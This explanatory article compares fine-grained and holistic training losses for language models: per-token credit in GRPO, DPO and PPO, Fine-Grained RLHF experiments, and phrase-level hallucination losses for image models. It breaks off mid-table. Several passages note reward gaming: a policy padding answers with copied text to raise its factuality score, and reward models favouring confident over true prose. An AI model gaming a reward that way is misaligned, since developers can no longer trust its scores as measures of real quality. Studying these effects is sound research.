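# Fine-Grained and Holistic Training Losses for Aligning Language Models

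## How a training signal reaches each word of an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text, then correct it in a stage called post-training to make its answers more accurate, more useful and less harmful. Each correction starts with a training signal, a measure of how good an answer was, which an algorithm uses to make small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The signal can be holistic, with one score or preference for the whole answer, or fine-grained, with separate scores, labels or weights for parts of the answer, which may be sentences, phrases or single tokens.

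The choice between them matters a good deal for hallucinations, statements that are false or that the document or image given to the model does not support. A hallucination often sits in a few tokens, such as a wrong date in an otherwise sound summary. Helpfulness is harder to pin on particular words: *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) makes the point that deciding whether an answer is useful, or follows the instructions, often takes a judgement of the complete response in context. From this contrast comes the hypothesis that the experiments below put to the test, and which researchers training models to describe images have stated outright for hallucinated phrases: local errors suit local losses, and global qualities suit global ones. (A loss is the quantity that training drives down.)

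### The common formula

Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one. The program draws a token from them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Write $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. For an answer of $T$ tokens:

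$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Nearly everything else about how a training signal reaches each token follows from this, because the usual post-training methods all raise or lower the log-probability of answers.

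Supervised fine-tuning is the plainest case. Someone supplies a good answer $y$, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every token of the demonstration has a weight of one, so if the demonstration contains a wrong date, the model learns it with the same weight as every other token.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The model writes its own answer, and a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or an automatic checker gives it a score $R(x,y)$. The aim is to maximise the average score, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$. Sampling is not something one can differentiate through directly, but the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ gets round the difficulty and yields the policy gradient:

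$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R(x,y) - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, for instance the average score of answers to that prompt. The difference $R - b$ is the simplest form of the advantage, a measure of how much better than expected the answer was. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative one lowers it. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations deliberately treat the entire completion as a single action, so all its tokens are pushed in the same direction. The drawback, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, is that a single score at the end of a long answer gives little information about which of its tokens earned that score.

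GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, obtains its baseline by sampling. The model writes $G$ answers to the same prompt. If their rewards have mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s_R$, answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}$$

Suppose a group has eight answers, four of them faithful to the source document, with reward 1, and four containing an error, with reward 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each faithful answer has an advantage of +1 and each faulty one an advantage of −1. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show how the standard objective then copies this one number to every token of the answer and divides by the answer's length. (The full objective also multiplies each token's term by an importance ratio, which corrects for the use of answers from a slightly older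 version of the model, and whether to compute that ratio per token or per sequence, a choice that *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) discusses, is a different matter from the division of credit.)

Direct preference optimization, DPO, works from stored pairs of answers, a preferred one $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$. It needs no separate reward model, only a frozen reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

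$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,[\rho(y^w) - \rho(y^l)], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ measures how much the log-probability of an answer has risen above its value under the reference model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. Differentiating the loss gives each token of the preferred answer the weight $\beta c$ and each token of the rejected answer the weight $-\beta c$, where $c = \sigma(-m)$. The value of $c$ is close to one while the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and it shrinks towards zero once the model ranks the pair correctly.

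| Method | Text used for training | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | a demonstration | 1 |
| Policy gradient | the model's own answer | $R - b$ |
| GRPO | a group of the model's own answers | $A_i$ divided by the answer's length |
| DPO | a stored pair of answers | $+\beta c$ in the preferred answer, $-\beta c$ in the rejected one |

In every row, the parameters move in the direction of a sum over tokens, $\sum_t w_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where the weight $w_t$ is the same for every token in an answer. So even the most holistic of these losses acts on tokens, and the dispute is over how to weight them. *ARCA* (2026) compares the policy gradient with equal credit to the same formula with a separate $w_t$ for each token. Both use the same reward but distribute it differently over the answer.

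Reinforcement learning usually includes one more term, the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model near the reference model. In its sampled form it subtracts from the reward

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This penalty is also a sum over tokens, and its terms differ from one token to the next. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, applies a separate penalty to each token, while GRPO, as Lambert describes it, normally adds the penalty to the loss instead of the reward. A training run with a purely holistic reward may therefore still contain a token-level signal, though one unrelated to truth or helpfulness.

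### Fine judgement and fine credit

"Fine-grained" can describe two separate choices. The granularity of judgement is the size of the unit checked for errors. The granularity of credit is the size of the unit whose probability the training step raises or lowers separately.

A checker might break an answer into twenty claims, compare each with the source document, find eighteen supported and return a score of 0.9. That judgement is fine-grained, but if GRPO then converts the 0.9 into a single advantage for the whole answer, the credit is as coarse as if the checker had given the answer one overall rating. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of hallucinations discussed in a later section, uses this arrangement as one of its baselines.

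A single score for a whole answer is also commonly turned into a separate training signal for each token. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a holistic form of PPO as its point of comparison. In this form, a reward model scores the whole answer and the algorithm attaches that score to the last token. PPO also trains a value model, which estimates at every position how much reward is still to come. A token gets a positive advantage if it raises that estimate and a negative one if it lowers it, so the accuracy of the credit each token receives depends on the value model's estimates.

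Some methods use more detailed scores and also assign credit more finely. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO in which a scorer rewards each step of a solution, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. If such a method beats ordinary GRPO, the improvement could come from the extra information in the step scores or from how the algorithm distributes it across tokens. A comparison isolates the effect of finer credit assignment only if both methods use the same judgements.

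### One hundred tokens, three of them wrong

A 100-token answer about a company's accounts might contain three tokens that state a wrong figure, 40 that state facts supported by the source document, and 57 neutral tokens, the connecting words and phrases that make no checkable claim. This error rate is realistic, since Li and colleagues measured an average of 2.77% hallucinated tokens in one model's answers to financial questions.

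Put this answer into the group of eight above, where any error means a reward of 0. Its advantage is −1, and the update pushes down all 100 tokens, each with a weight of −1/100. Three per cent of the total push lands on the mistake. Forty per cent lands on correct facts, and the rest on words that were neither right nor wrong. (Tokens share parameters, so the probability of a given token after the update also depends on what happened to the other 99. The weights show only the direction in which each token's own term pulls.)

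A claim-level score with the same uniform credit would change the size of the update but still spread it equally over every token. It could even reverse the update's sign. If the other seven answers contain more errors than this one, its advantage is positive, and the update makes the three wrong tokens more likely along with the rest. Token-level credit could instead assign −1 to the three wrong tokens and zero to the others. It could also add a compensating positive weight to the supported facts, as in the balanced scheme of Li and colleagues.

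### The case for the whole-answer signal

These problems with holistic training apply to a single sample. The policy gradient averages over many samples, which makes them much less severe.

Consider one position in the answer. Let $V$ be the expected reward given the text before it, and let $Q$ be the expected reward given that text and the token $y_t$ that comes next. Since the probabilities at any position add up to one, the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over all possible tokens is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Any quantity that does not depend on the choice of $y_t$ therefore drops out of the average, and

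$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q - V)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The right-hand side weights each token by its effect on the expected reward, which is what token-level credit is meant to do. The whole-answer score produces the same weighting on average, without anyone having to locate an error.

Suppose one of the forty supported tokens in the example is a correct date, and that writing it doesn't affect whether the model gets the revenue figure wrong. The date then appears in both faithful and faulty answers, so it receives +1 about as often as −1, and its net push tends to zero. The wrong figure appears only in faulty answers, so it receives −1 every time. Any harm to the correct date in a single update is noise, which more samples reduce.

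The argument holds only if the answers come from the current model, or are "on-policy". Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the gradient computed in practice is guaranteed to match the true one only when the model that wrote the samples is the same as the model in training. Even numerical differences between the software for generating text and the software for training, they add, break the match. For a 4,096-token answer with a small mismatch at each token, the classical worst-case bound on the resulting error is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. A bound that loose no longer guarantees that the gradient is accurate, but it does not prove that training goes wrong.

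The baseline must also be independent of the answer it applies to. Averaging the rewards of the *other* answers in the group meets this condition exactly, as Lambert notes. GRPO's mean includes the answer's own reward, but this only shrinks the expected gradient by a constant factor. In practice, GRPO is only roughly unbiased because of its two divisions. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail, and dividing by length, as Shen and colleagues explain, gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

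Finally, "unbiased" means unbiased with respect to the expected reward. If the reward model scores confident prose higher than true prose, even unlimited sampling will produce a confident model. Training serves the developer's objective only to the extent that $R$ measures it.

This defence doesn't apply to DPO, because its pairs are normally a fixed set and often come from another model. DPO has a weaker form of cancellation: where the two answers in a pair begin with the same words, the terms for those words are equal and opposite, so they cancel. After the answers diverge, each pass over the pair lowers the probability of a correct fact in the rejected answer, and there are no new samples to raise it again.

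*BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair faulty programs, derives a variance for the gradient estimate under a whole-answer reward that grows in proportion to the answer's length. For a 100-token patch with 20 edited tokens, perfect allocation of credit would cut the variance fivefold. With three wrong tokens in a hundred, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 33-fold, again assuming perfect allocation. Li and colleagues prove a more cautious result in the appendix to *BALTO*. Under simplifying assumptions about how the gradients of different tokens correlate, their localised credit has the lower variance when the number of wrong tokens is below half the square root of the length, which means fewer than five for 100 tokens. The proof covers only the variance that remains once the reward and the positions of the right and wrong tokens are fixed, and they acknowledge that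 it does not settle which method has the lower total variance.

Token-level signals carry a different risk, which is that they can be biased. Suppose the wrong figure follows the words "profits rose by", and the source document gives no figure for profits. Once the model has written "by", it is almost certain to invent a number. A checker that marks only the number gives "by" a weight of zero, so training teaches the model to invent a different number. The true $Q - V$ for "by" is negative, which a whole-answer score would reveal only over many samples. More samples do not fix the token-level signal, because its average is wrong, and the update no longer follows the gradient of the developer's original objective.

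Finer credit need not have this defect. If we knew $V$ exactly at every position, we could weight each token by its true advantage and have far less noise without any bias. In practice, we have to estimate $V$ or use labels from a detector in its place. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes the standard tradeoff, in which observed rewards are unbiased but lead to high variance and unstable training, while learned values reduce the variance but introduce bias wherever they are inaccurate. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls the balance between the two.

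The hypothesis therefore depends on how accurate the labels are. A checker with the source document can often find a wrong date, so a local penalty should remove a lot of noise while adding only a little bias. No one can be as confident about which words make an answer helpful, so the bias there may well do more harm than the noise did.

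## Human feedback on sentences and error types in Fine-Grained RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with people comparing whole answers. In 2023, Wu and colleagues instead asked people to mark the faulty parts of an answer, and used those marks to build a training method called Fine-Grained RLHF. Unlike usual RLHF, it rewards the language model after every segment of an answer, an idea already familiar from step-by-step rewards in mathematics, and uses separate reward models to detect different kinds of error. One of their two experiments changes only the timing of the reward, while the other also changes the kinds of error, so the first is much better evidence about credit assignment.

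### The combined reward

Training uses PPO, the policy-gradient method with a value model described above. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The formula combines $K$ reward models. Model $k$ scores an answer in $L_k$ segments. The formula multiplies the score for segment $j$ by a weight $w_k$ and assigns the result to the segment's last token, at position $T_j^k$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one at that token and zero elsewhere. The final term is the KL penalty on each token. With one reward model and one segment covering the whole answer, the formula reduces to ordinary holistic RLHF.

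Although the score sits on one token, PPO passes it back to earlier ones. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\big(r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text written before token $t$, $V$ is the value model's estimate of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose $\gamma = 1$. A reward that arrives 40 tokens later then enters the advantage directly with weight $\lambda^{40}$, which is about 0.67 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and only 0.13 for $\lambda = 0.95$. The value model's estimates have to make up the rest. A score at the end of a sentence therefore reaches the words of that sentence with much less help from the value model than a score at the end of the answer.

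### Toxic sentences

The first experiment trained GPT-2 large to continue pieces of web text without producing toxic continuations. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings known to provoke toxic ones, and the model could write up to 48 tokens after each. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier that gives a text a score $P$ between 0 (harmless) and 1 (toxic).

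In the holistic version, a finished text $y$ earned $1 - P(y)$ at its last token. In the sentence-level version the classifier ran again after every sentence, and sentence $j$ earned the drop in toxicity that it caused:

$$r_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

When we add up these rewards, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last scores survive:

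$$\sum_j r_j = P(\varnothing) - P(y) = \big[1 - P(y)\big] + \big[P(\varnothing) - 1\big]$$

The score before the first sentence, $P(\varnothing)$, doesn't depend on anything the model writes, so the two versions give every text the same total reward up to a constant, but at different times. For example, if the running score of a three-sentence text goes from 0 to 0.05, then 0.65, then 0.60, the holistic reward is 0.40, all given at the end. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.60 and +0.05. They sum to −0.60, one less than the holistic reward, and the large penalty comes at the end of the second sentence, which is the toxic one.

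### Why the goal stays the same

Adding intermediate rewards to make learning easier is known as reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. In one early case, a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for progress towards its goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and found a form that is safe. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. (For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far.) Then add to the reward for each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ the quantity

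$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a cyclist who rides in a loop returns to the starting potential and gains nothing. More generally, any policy that was best under the old reward is still best under the new one. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows, conversely, that any other change apart from rescaling the reward may make an inferior policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

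The sentence rewards for toxicity have this form. Here $\Phi$ is one minus the toxicity of the text so far, or zero once the answer is finished, and $\gamma = 1$. The reward for each sentence before the last is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the drop in toxicity. The reward for the last sentence is the holistic reward $1 - P(y)$ minus the potential just before it, which is also the drop in toxicity. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same theorem to another way of spreading a whole-answer reward over a text, and concludes that a policy optimal for the spread-out reward is also optimal for the original one.

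The theorem is about optimal policies, and a real training run stops well short of one, so shaping can still greatly affect how fast the model learns and how well it performs when training ends. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms that learn the value of each action, shaping has the same effect on every update as using the potential as the initial value estimate. PPO is not quite that kind of algorithm, but the idea carries over fairly well. Its value model already turns a reward at the end of an answer into a signal for each token, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as part of the reason such sparse rewards work. The sentence rewards amount to a good first estimate of how toxic a half-written text is, which the value model would otherwise have to learn.

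That estimate proved very useful. Wu and colleagues measured toxicity by drawing four continuations per prompt, taking the highest toxicity score, and averaging those scores over prompts. They measured fluency by perplexity, which reflects how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
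| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

These are averages over three runs. The model also needed fewer training samples to reduce toxicity to a given level with the sentence-level reward.

The comparison is not perfectly clean, because Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately. They settled on a KL weight of $\beta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.99$ for the holistic version, and $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ for the sentence-level one. The rewards agree up to a constant, but the full objectives do not, because the holistic version penalizes divergence from the starting model three times as heavily. This probably exaggerates the gap in toxicity, since a higher KL weight gave lower perplexity and higher toxicity in the tuning runs. But it can't explain the sentence-level version's whole advantage. Lowering $\beta$ for the holistic version should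 reduce its toxicity but raise its perplexity, which was already the worse of the two. If that tradeoff holds generally, no choice of $\beta$ would make the holistic version better on both measures.

I think the value model is a bigger reason for doubt. It was initialized from GPT-2 base, which is smaller than the policy, because memory was limited. A better value model might have learned on its own which sentence was toxic. Perspective also supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the results may miss toxicity that it doesn't detect. Even so, the experiment shows fairly directly that finer credit assignment can help when the underlying goal is the same.

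### Three kinds of error in answers to questions

The second experiment is closer to the problem of hallucination. It uses QA-Feedback, a dataset that Wu and colleagues built from an existing collection of ambiguous factual questions, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two people held the office. The model receives a question with relevant Wikipedia passages and writes an answer of a few sentences. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The policy, T5-large, first learned from 1,000 human-written answers. People then criticised its answers to the remaining questions.

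The researchers used a qualification task to select fifteen crowd workers, who marked three types of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; claims that the passages contradict or do not support; and missing information. The first type made up 76% of the marked spans and the second made up the other 24%. The 24% excludes any false claims in irrelevant text, because workers did not check that text for truth. Three quarters of the answers were missing some information.

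To measure agreement, two workers labelled each of 300 examples. They seldom chose exactly the same span, but they agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%, and on whether an answer was complete in 85%. The last figure overstates their agreement, because two people who each called three quarters of answers incomplete at random would agree 62.5% of the time. These results determined the size of the segments, which are much larger than a token because workers did not agree reliably at finer levels. A sentence with one wrong date therefore receives a single penalty for the whole sentence.

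Marking errors took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65 on average, the same as collecting preferences. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. In six minutes, a worker either marked and corrected the errors in one answer or made six pairwise comparisons among four answers. Workers on both tasks could see a human-written answer. Wu and colleagues say that workers should not need one to mark errors in practice, but having one may have made the work quicker.

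From the marks they trained three reward models, and from the preferences a fourth for the holistic baseline:

| Reward model | Unit judged | Output | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | sub-sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 | 69.6% |
| Factuality | sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | whole answer | a number | 0.3 | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | whole answer | a number | – | 57.2% |

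The accuracies measure different tasks. The relevance and factuality models label single segments, and about 68% of the sentences in the factuality model's training data were free of error, so a model that always answered "no error" would score nearly 68% on similar data. The other two models choose the better of two answers, where guessing gives 50%. A program generated the completeness pairs by counting how many relevant passage sentences each answer covered, and that rule is probably easier to learn than human preferences. Still, the holistic baseline learned from a reward model that predicted which answer people preferred with only 57.2% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

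### What improved

On the test questions, the factuality model found errors in 25.1% of sentences before reinforcement learning, 21.9% after training on preferences, and 18.4% after Fine-Grained RLHF. Training on preferences, which uses a holistic signal, thus achieved almost half of the improvement that Fine-Grained RLHF did. The share of sub-sentences with a predicted relevance error was 48.7% both before and after Fine-Grained RLHF, but rose to 51.8% after training on preferences. These figures are biased towards Fine-Grained RLHF because it was trained against the same models that produced them, so the human evaluation matters more.

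Workers examined answers to 200 test questions and found fewer factual errors with Fine-Grained RLHF than with preference training. They judged the Fine-Grained RLHF answers more complete on 39 questions (19.5%) and less complete on 19 (9.5%), with the rest tied. On overall quality, they preferred Fine-Grained RLHF on 61 questions (30.5%) and preference training on 49 (24.5%), and called the other 90 (45%) a tie. If workers had no real preference, a gap in overall quality at least this wide would still occur more than a quarter of the time. The gap in completeness would be much less likely to arise by chance.

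This pattern fits the hypothesis that local signals suit local errors, but only weakly supports it, because Fine-Grained RLHF differs from the baseline in its error categories, reward density, human data, reward model accuracy, KL weight and $\lambda$. A cleaner baseline would add up the same three rewards and deliver the total at the last token. This would hold the judgements fixed and change only the credit assignment, as in the toxicity experiment. As it stands, the gain may come as much from asking people clearer questions as from telling the model where its mistakes were.

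### Rewards that pull against each other

The relevance and factuality rewards add for each good segment and subtract for each bad one, so their total depends on the answer's length, whereas the toxicity rewards cancel down to a fixed score for the finished answer. A further sentence with no commas, no irrelevance and no factual error adds $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, before the KL penalty and any change in completeness. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, warns more generally that repeated bonuses for each step lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping and can favour longer sequences of actions.

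Wu and colleagues saw how much the balance matters when they removed one reward model at a time. The scores below come from the development questions. The relevance and factuality scores are the shares of segments without a predicted error, and the completeness score is the average output of its reward model.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
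| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.69 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.76 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.31 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.08 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.92 |

The lengths are probably in tokens. Wu and colleagues do not state the unit, but human-written answers average about 65 words, and a model trained to imitate them would be unlikely to write 97 words. If so, answers came close to the limit of 200 tokens without the relevance reward. The model filled them by copying from the passages.

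One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that sank off Italy in 2012. The passages give only the total cost of the disaster, about $2 billion, including compensation and scrapping. The model trained without the relevance reward recounted the whole salvage and gave the total twice. The model trained without the factuality reward answered in one sentence, incorrectly, that raising the ship had cost $2 billion. The model trained with all three rewards correctly described the $2 billion as the cost of the disaster, but did not say explicitly that the passages lacked the cost of raising the ship.

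The same conflict appears when all three rewards remain and only the weight on relevance changes. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length on the test questions from 109.63 to 74.92, and the share of sentences without a predicted factual error fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to customise a model for users who want shorter or longer answers. The result also shows that a factuality score can improve without better knowledge. More than 80% of the factual errors that people marked were in the direct answer to the question, so extra background copied from the passages raises the share of correct sentences even if the direct answer is as wrong as before. The factuality model also made many of its mistakes on sentences that paraphrased the passages, which may have further encouraged the policy to copy. Padding alone is unlikely to explain the main result,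 though, since answers grew by only about 5% with all three rewards.

### Costs and later tests

Finer rewards need more computation. The toxicity experiment called the classifier once per sentence instead of once per text, and the question-answering experiment kept three reward models in memory, although this added only about 1% to training time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that finer rewards also take more human effort, because someone has to decide for every new task which errors matter and how large the segments should be. Their annotators were carefully selected and supervised, and feedback from ordinary users would be noisier.

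*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) later found that fine-grained rewards beat holistic ones on almost all measures with LLaMA-2, a larger and newer model than T5. The advantage was wider for rejection sampling than for reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling normally means generating several candidates, keeping those with the best scores and fine-tuning on them. Because the fine-tuning step weights every token of the chosen text equally, much of the benefit there probably came from choosing better examples rather than from assigning credit to particular tokens.

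More accurate reward models do not necessarily produce better language models, however. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5 on QA-Feedback with reward models of varying quality, including factuality models with accuracies from 64% to 77%. The best policies came from reward models of middling accuracy. The study evaluated the policies with other reward models, which were themselves only about 70% to 78% accurate, so measurement error may explain some of the paradox. The study also has no holistic baseline, but its results make it harder to attribute the whole advantage of Fine-Grained RLHF to the gap between 57.2% and the accuracies of the specific models.

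The strongest evidence against the value of error categories comes from image generation. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim, et al., 2024), which shares an author with Fine-Grained RLHF, compared ways to predict how satisfied people would be with about 5,000 generated images. A reward model trained directly on overall ratings did better than models that first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as distortion or whether the objects matched the prompt, and then combined them. It was also cheaper, assuming each attribute costs as much to label as an overall rating. The attribute scores came from other AI models instead of people. They described whole images without locating any fault, so the experiment tests only the value of categories. In a second, synthetic experiment, where the researchers knew which attributes determined the target, the finer feedback did help.

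## Penalising only the wrong phrase in image descriptions

Wu and colleagues penalised whole sentences because their annotators could not agree reliably on anything smaller. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) were able to penalise individual phrases because they inserted the errors into the text themselves and so knew where each one was. They argue that hallucinations, unlike helpfulness, can usually be traced to particular words. They also argue that a loss over the whole answer is a noisy way to remove hallucinations and damages the model's other abilities.

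Sarkar and colleagues experiment with vision-language models, which take an image along with the text prompt. Such models often mention objects that are not in the picture. LLaVA-v1.5, a widely used open model, listed a toothpick among the utensils in one image and answered yes when asked whether a picture of a wedding cake contained a tie. The researchers attribute these errors to two tendencies learned from the training data: naming things that often appear together and answering yes to most questions. They call their loss Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment (DPA) and the resulting models HALVA.

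### Planting the errors

The images came from Visual Genome, a dataset of 108,000 pictures with detailed annotations of the objects in them. Gemini Vision Pro, a Google model, wrote a correct description of each chosen image from the picture and its annotations, then replaced true phrases in the description with false ones. For about 9,000 examples it picked the replacements from lists of things that often occur alongside the true object, and for about 11,000 it chose something of a similar type. A man skateboarding in a white shirt and blue jeans became a woman rollerblading in a black dress and red sneakers. Another 1,500 examples were yes-or-no questions with the answer reversed, bringing the total to about 21,500.

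This is cheap, but some of the labels are wrong. Gemini did not see the image when it wrote the false version, and some of its replacements are true. One published training pair changes a man on a snowy slope to a person on a snowy hill, and the loss penalises "person" and "hill" anyway. The planted errors are also much denser than natural ones. The false versions contain an average of 8.1 changed phrases in 49 words, whereas the annotators for *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) corrected only 2.65 segments in 64 words of another model's answers.

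### The loss for one phrase

Let $p_i^c$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th correct phrase, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and let $p_i^h$ be the same for the hallucinated phrase that replaced it. With $N$ replacements in a description, the alignment loss is

$$L_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{p_i^c}{p_i^c + p_i^h}$$

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model gives "white" 0.4 and then "shirt" 0.5, so $p^c = 0.20$ for the correct phrase "white shirt". In the false description, which replaces it with "black dress", the model gives "black" 0.5 and then "dress" 0.6, so $p^h = 0.30$. The loss for this pair is $-\log(0.20/0.50) \approx 0.92$. If training raises $p^c$ to 0.30 and lowers $p^h$ to 0.10, the loss falls to $-\log(0.30/0.40) \approx 0.29$.

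Differentiating gives each token's weight. Before the division by $N$, every token of the correct phrase has weight $p^h/(p^c+p^h)$, which is 0.6 in the example, and every token of the false phrase has weight −0.6. All other tokens have weight zero.

The expression equals $-\log\sigma(\log p^c - \log p^h)$, so it is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, applied to one phrase at a time. Besides changing which tokens count, DPA gives each phrase its own factor. In DPO, a pair of answers shares one factor $c$, which can shrink while the model still gets a phrase wrong.

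The model computes the probability of the false phrase "black dress" after the words "A young woman in a", because the false description has already changed "man" to "woman". Part of the training therefore teaches the model what not to write after a mistake it may never make.

The second part of the loss is a KL term that holds the model near its starting point:

$$L_d = \sum_j \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_r, y_{r,<j}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x_r, y_{r,<j})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x_r, y_{r,<j})}$$

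Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary at each position $j$. The sum over the vocabulary comes from the pseudo-code, whereas the printed equation includes only the token that occurs at that position. The full objective is $L_a + \alpha L_d$, with $\alpha = 0.4$ for the 7B-parameter model.

The reference text $(x_r, y_r)$ can differ from the text with the planted errors. In the main experiments, it came from the instruction data the base model was originally trained on. So $L_a$ changes a few phrases in new descriptions, while $L_d$ keeps the model's predictions on that earlier data stable.

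### What happened to the 7B model

Sarkar and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-v1.5 and the 13B version of VILA-v1.5, another open model. They adjusted a small set of weights added to the language part of each model, using one pass over the data (342 updates). They compared their 7B model with two earlier methods that start from the same LLaVA model. HA-DPO applies DPO to whole answers, training the model to favour corrected descriptions over hallucinated ones. EOS, named after the end-of-sequence token, targets when the model stops writing.

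CHAIR, the main test for descriptions, compares the objects a description mentions with those in the image. Despite its name, its "sentence-level" score is the share of whole descriptions that mention at least one absent object. AMBER measures the same kind of error and how many of the real objects a description covers. It also has a separate set of yes-or-no questions. MME-Hall also uses yes-or-no questions, which cover the existence, number, position and colour of objects, and its maximum score is 800 points. VQA-v2 and TextVQA are general tests of answering questions about images.

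| | LLaVA-v1.5 7B | HA-DPO | EOS | HALVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, sentence level (lower is better) | 50.0 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| AMBER hallucination rate (lower is better) | 36.4 | 30.9 | 22.7 | 32.2 |
| AMBER coverage of real objects | 51.0 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
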